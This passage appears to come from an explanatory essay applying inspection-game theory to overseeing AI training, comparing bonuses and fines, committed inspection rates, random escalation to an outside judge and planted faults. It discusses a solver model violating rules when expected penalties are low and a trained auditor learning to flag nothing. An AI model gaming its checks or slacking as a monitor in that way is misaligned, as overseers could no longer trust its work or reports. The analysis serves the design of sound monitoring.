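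The choice between bonuses and fines depends on who pays the bonuses and who keeps the fines. If an employer does both, the payments change the inspector's incentives as well as the worker's. In the example, a further fine of 1 that goes to the auditor raises its reward for catching a violation from 3 to 4, and compliance rises from 62.5% to 70%. A bonus of 1 that the auditor must pay when it checks a compliant response raises its loss from that check from 1 to 2, and compliance falls to 50%. Auditing falls to 20% in both cases.

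This theory may understate how well bonuses work on people. In laboratory games where employers could reward or sanction workers with or without inspecting them, rewards were more effective. Agarwal and colleagues cite several experiments, including a comparison of bonuses and fines by Nosenzo and colleagues, as showing that heavier punishment reduces inspection but deters offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

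### Committing to an inspection rate

The problem disappears if the inspector can fix its rate in advance and keep to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a result by Maschler for an inspector who decides with a roulette wheel or another device whose probabilities the other player can verify. The inspector commits to essentially the same rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, but the other player always complies.

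In the example, if the auditor commits to checking 26% of responses, violating is always the worse choice for the solver, so compliance rises from 62.5% to 100% with one more check per hundred responses. Without the commitment, the auditor would stop checking at that rate as soon as the solver complied.

The designer has to make the commitment, because it lowers the auditor's reward. An auditor that checks 26% of fully compliant responses receives an average reward of −0.39 per response, compared with zero in the mixed equilibrium. The designer accepts this loss because the commitment produces compliance, which the auditor's rewards don't measure.

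A developer can usually commit to a fixed inspection rate more easily than a police force can. A program samples the responses to inspect, and it isn't trained to stop when violations become rare. The commitment also doesn't have to be credible to the policy, which responds only to the penalties it receives. In the running example, the fixed rate of 10% is enough to deter violations, but an auditor with the payoffs above would gradually lower the rate towards 8.3%, where 37.5% of responses would be violations.

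Fixing the inspection rate isn't enough if the inspector can still choose how carefully to look. If a trained auditor has learned to report nothing, sending it the selected responses won't catch violations. A reviewer who has begun to skim after reading hundreds of clean programs can miss them too. The commitment works if the selected responses go to a checker whose accuracy doesn't depend on how many violations it has found lately, such as a fixed set of tests or an expert on a fixed fee. The developer also has to keep paying for checks that find nothing.

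Agarwal and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where full checks are too expensive to use alone. A trained auditor screens every answer, and everything it flags goes to a judge outside the training loop, such as a human. The judge also receives a random share ρ of the unflagged answers. The program draws these after the answer and the flagging decision are final, and doesn't reveal the draw to the solver or the auditor. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both can be penalised, so the auditor can no longer be sure of avoiding a penalty by leaving an answer unflagged.

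If the auditor fails, the random share has to deter violations by itself, as in the earlier combination of a lie detector and random checks. Suppose ρ is 5%, the judge is always right and the gap is 4. If the auditor flags 80% of violations, 81% of them reach the judge and the expected penalty is 3.24. If the auditor flags nothing, the expected penalty drops to 0.2, which is less than the gain of 1.

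Penalising exposed misses makes flagging nothing less attractive but doesn't rule it out. With the earlier payoffs, the auditor flags an answer if it estimates the chance of an error to be above 37.5%. A penalty of 20 for each exposed miss lowers that threshold to 30%. If the error rate is below 30%, an auditor that can't tell good answers from bad ones still does better by flagging nothing. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this scheme in training.

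Another way to keep an auditor working is to plant violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by David Rahman, which shows that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring takes effort. A developer could mix programs with known faults in with the solver's. If 5% of programs are planted faults and the solver never violates, a catch reward above 29 makes checking worthwhile for the auditor in the example. The auditor would then check everything, so this method suits cases where checks take few resources but it is hard to keep the auditor attentive.
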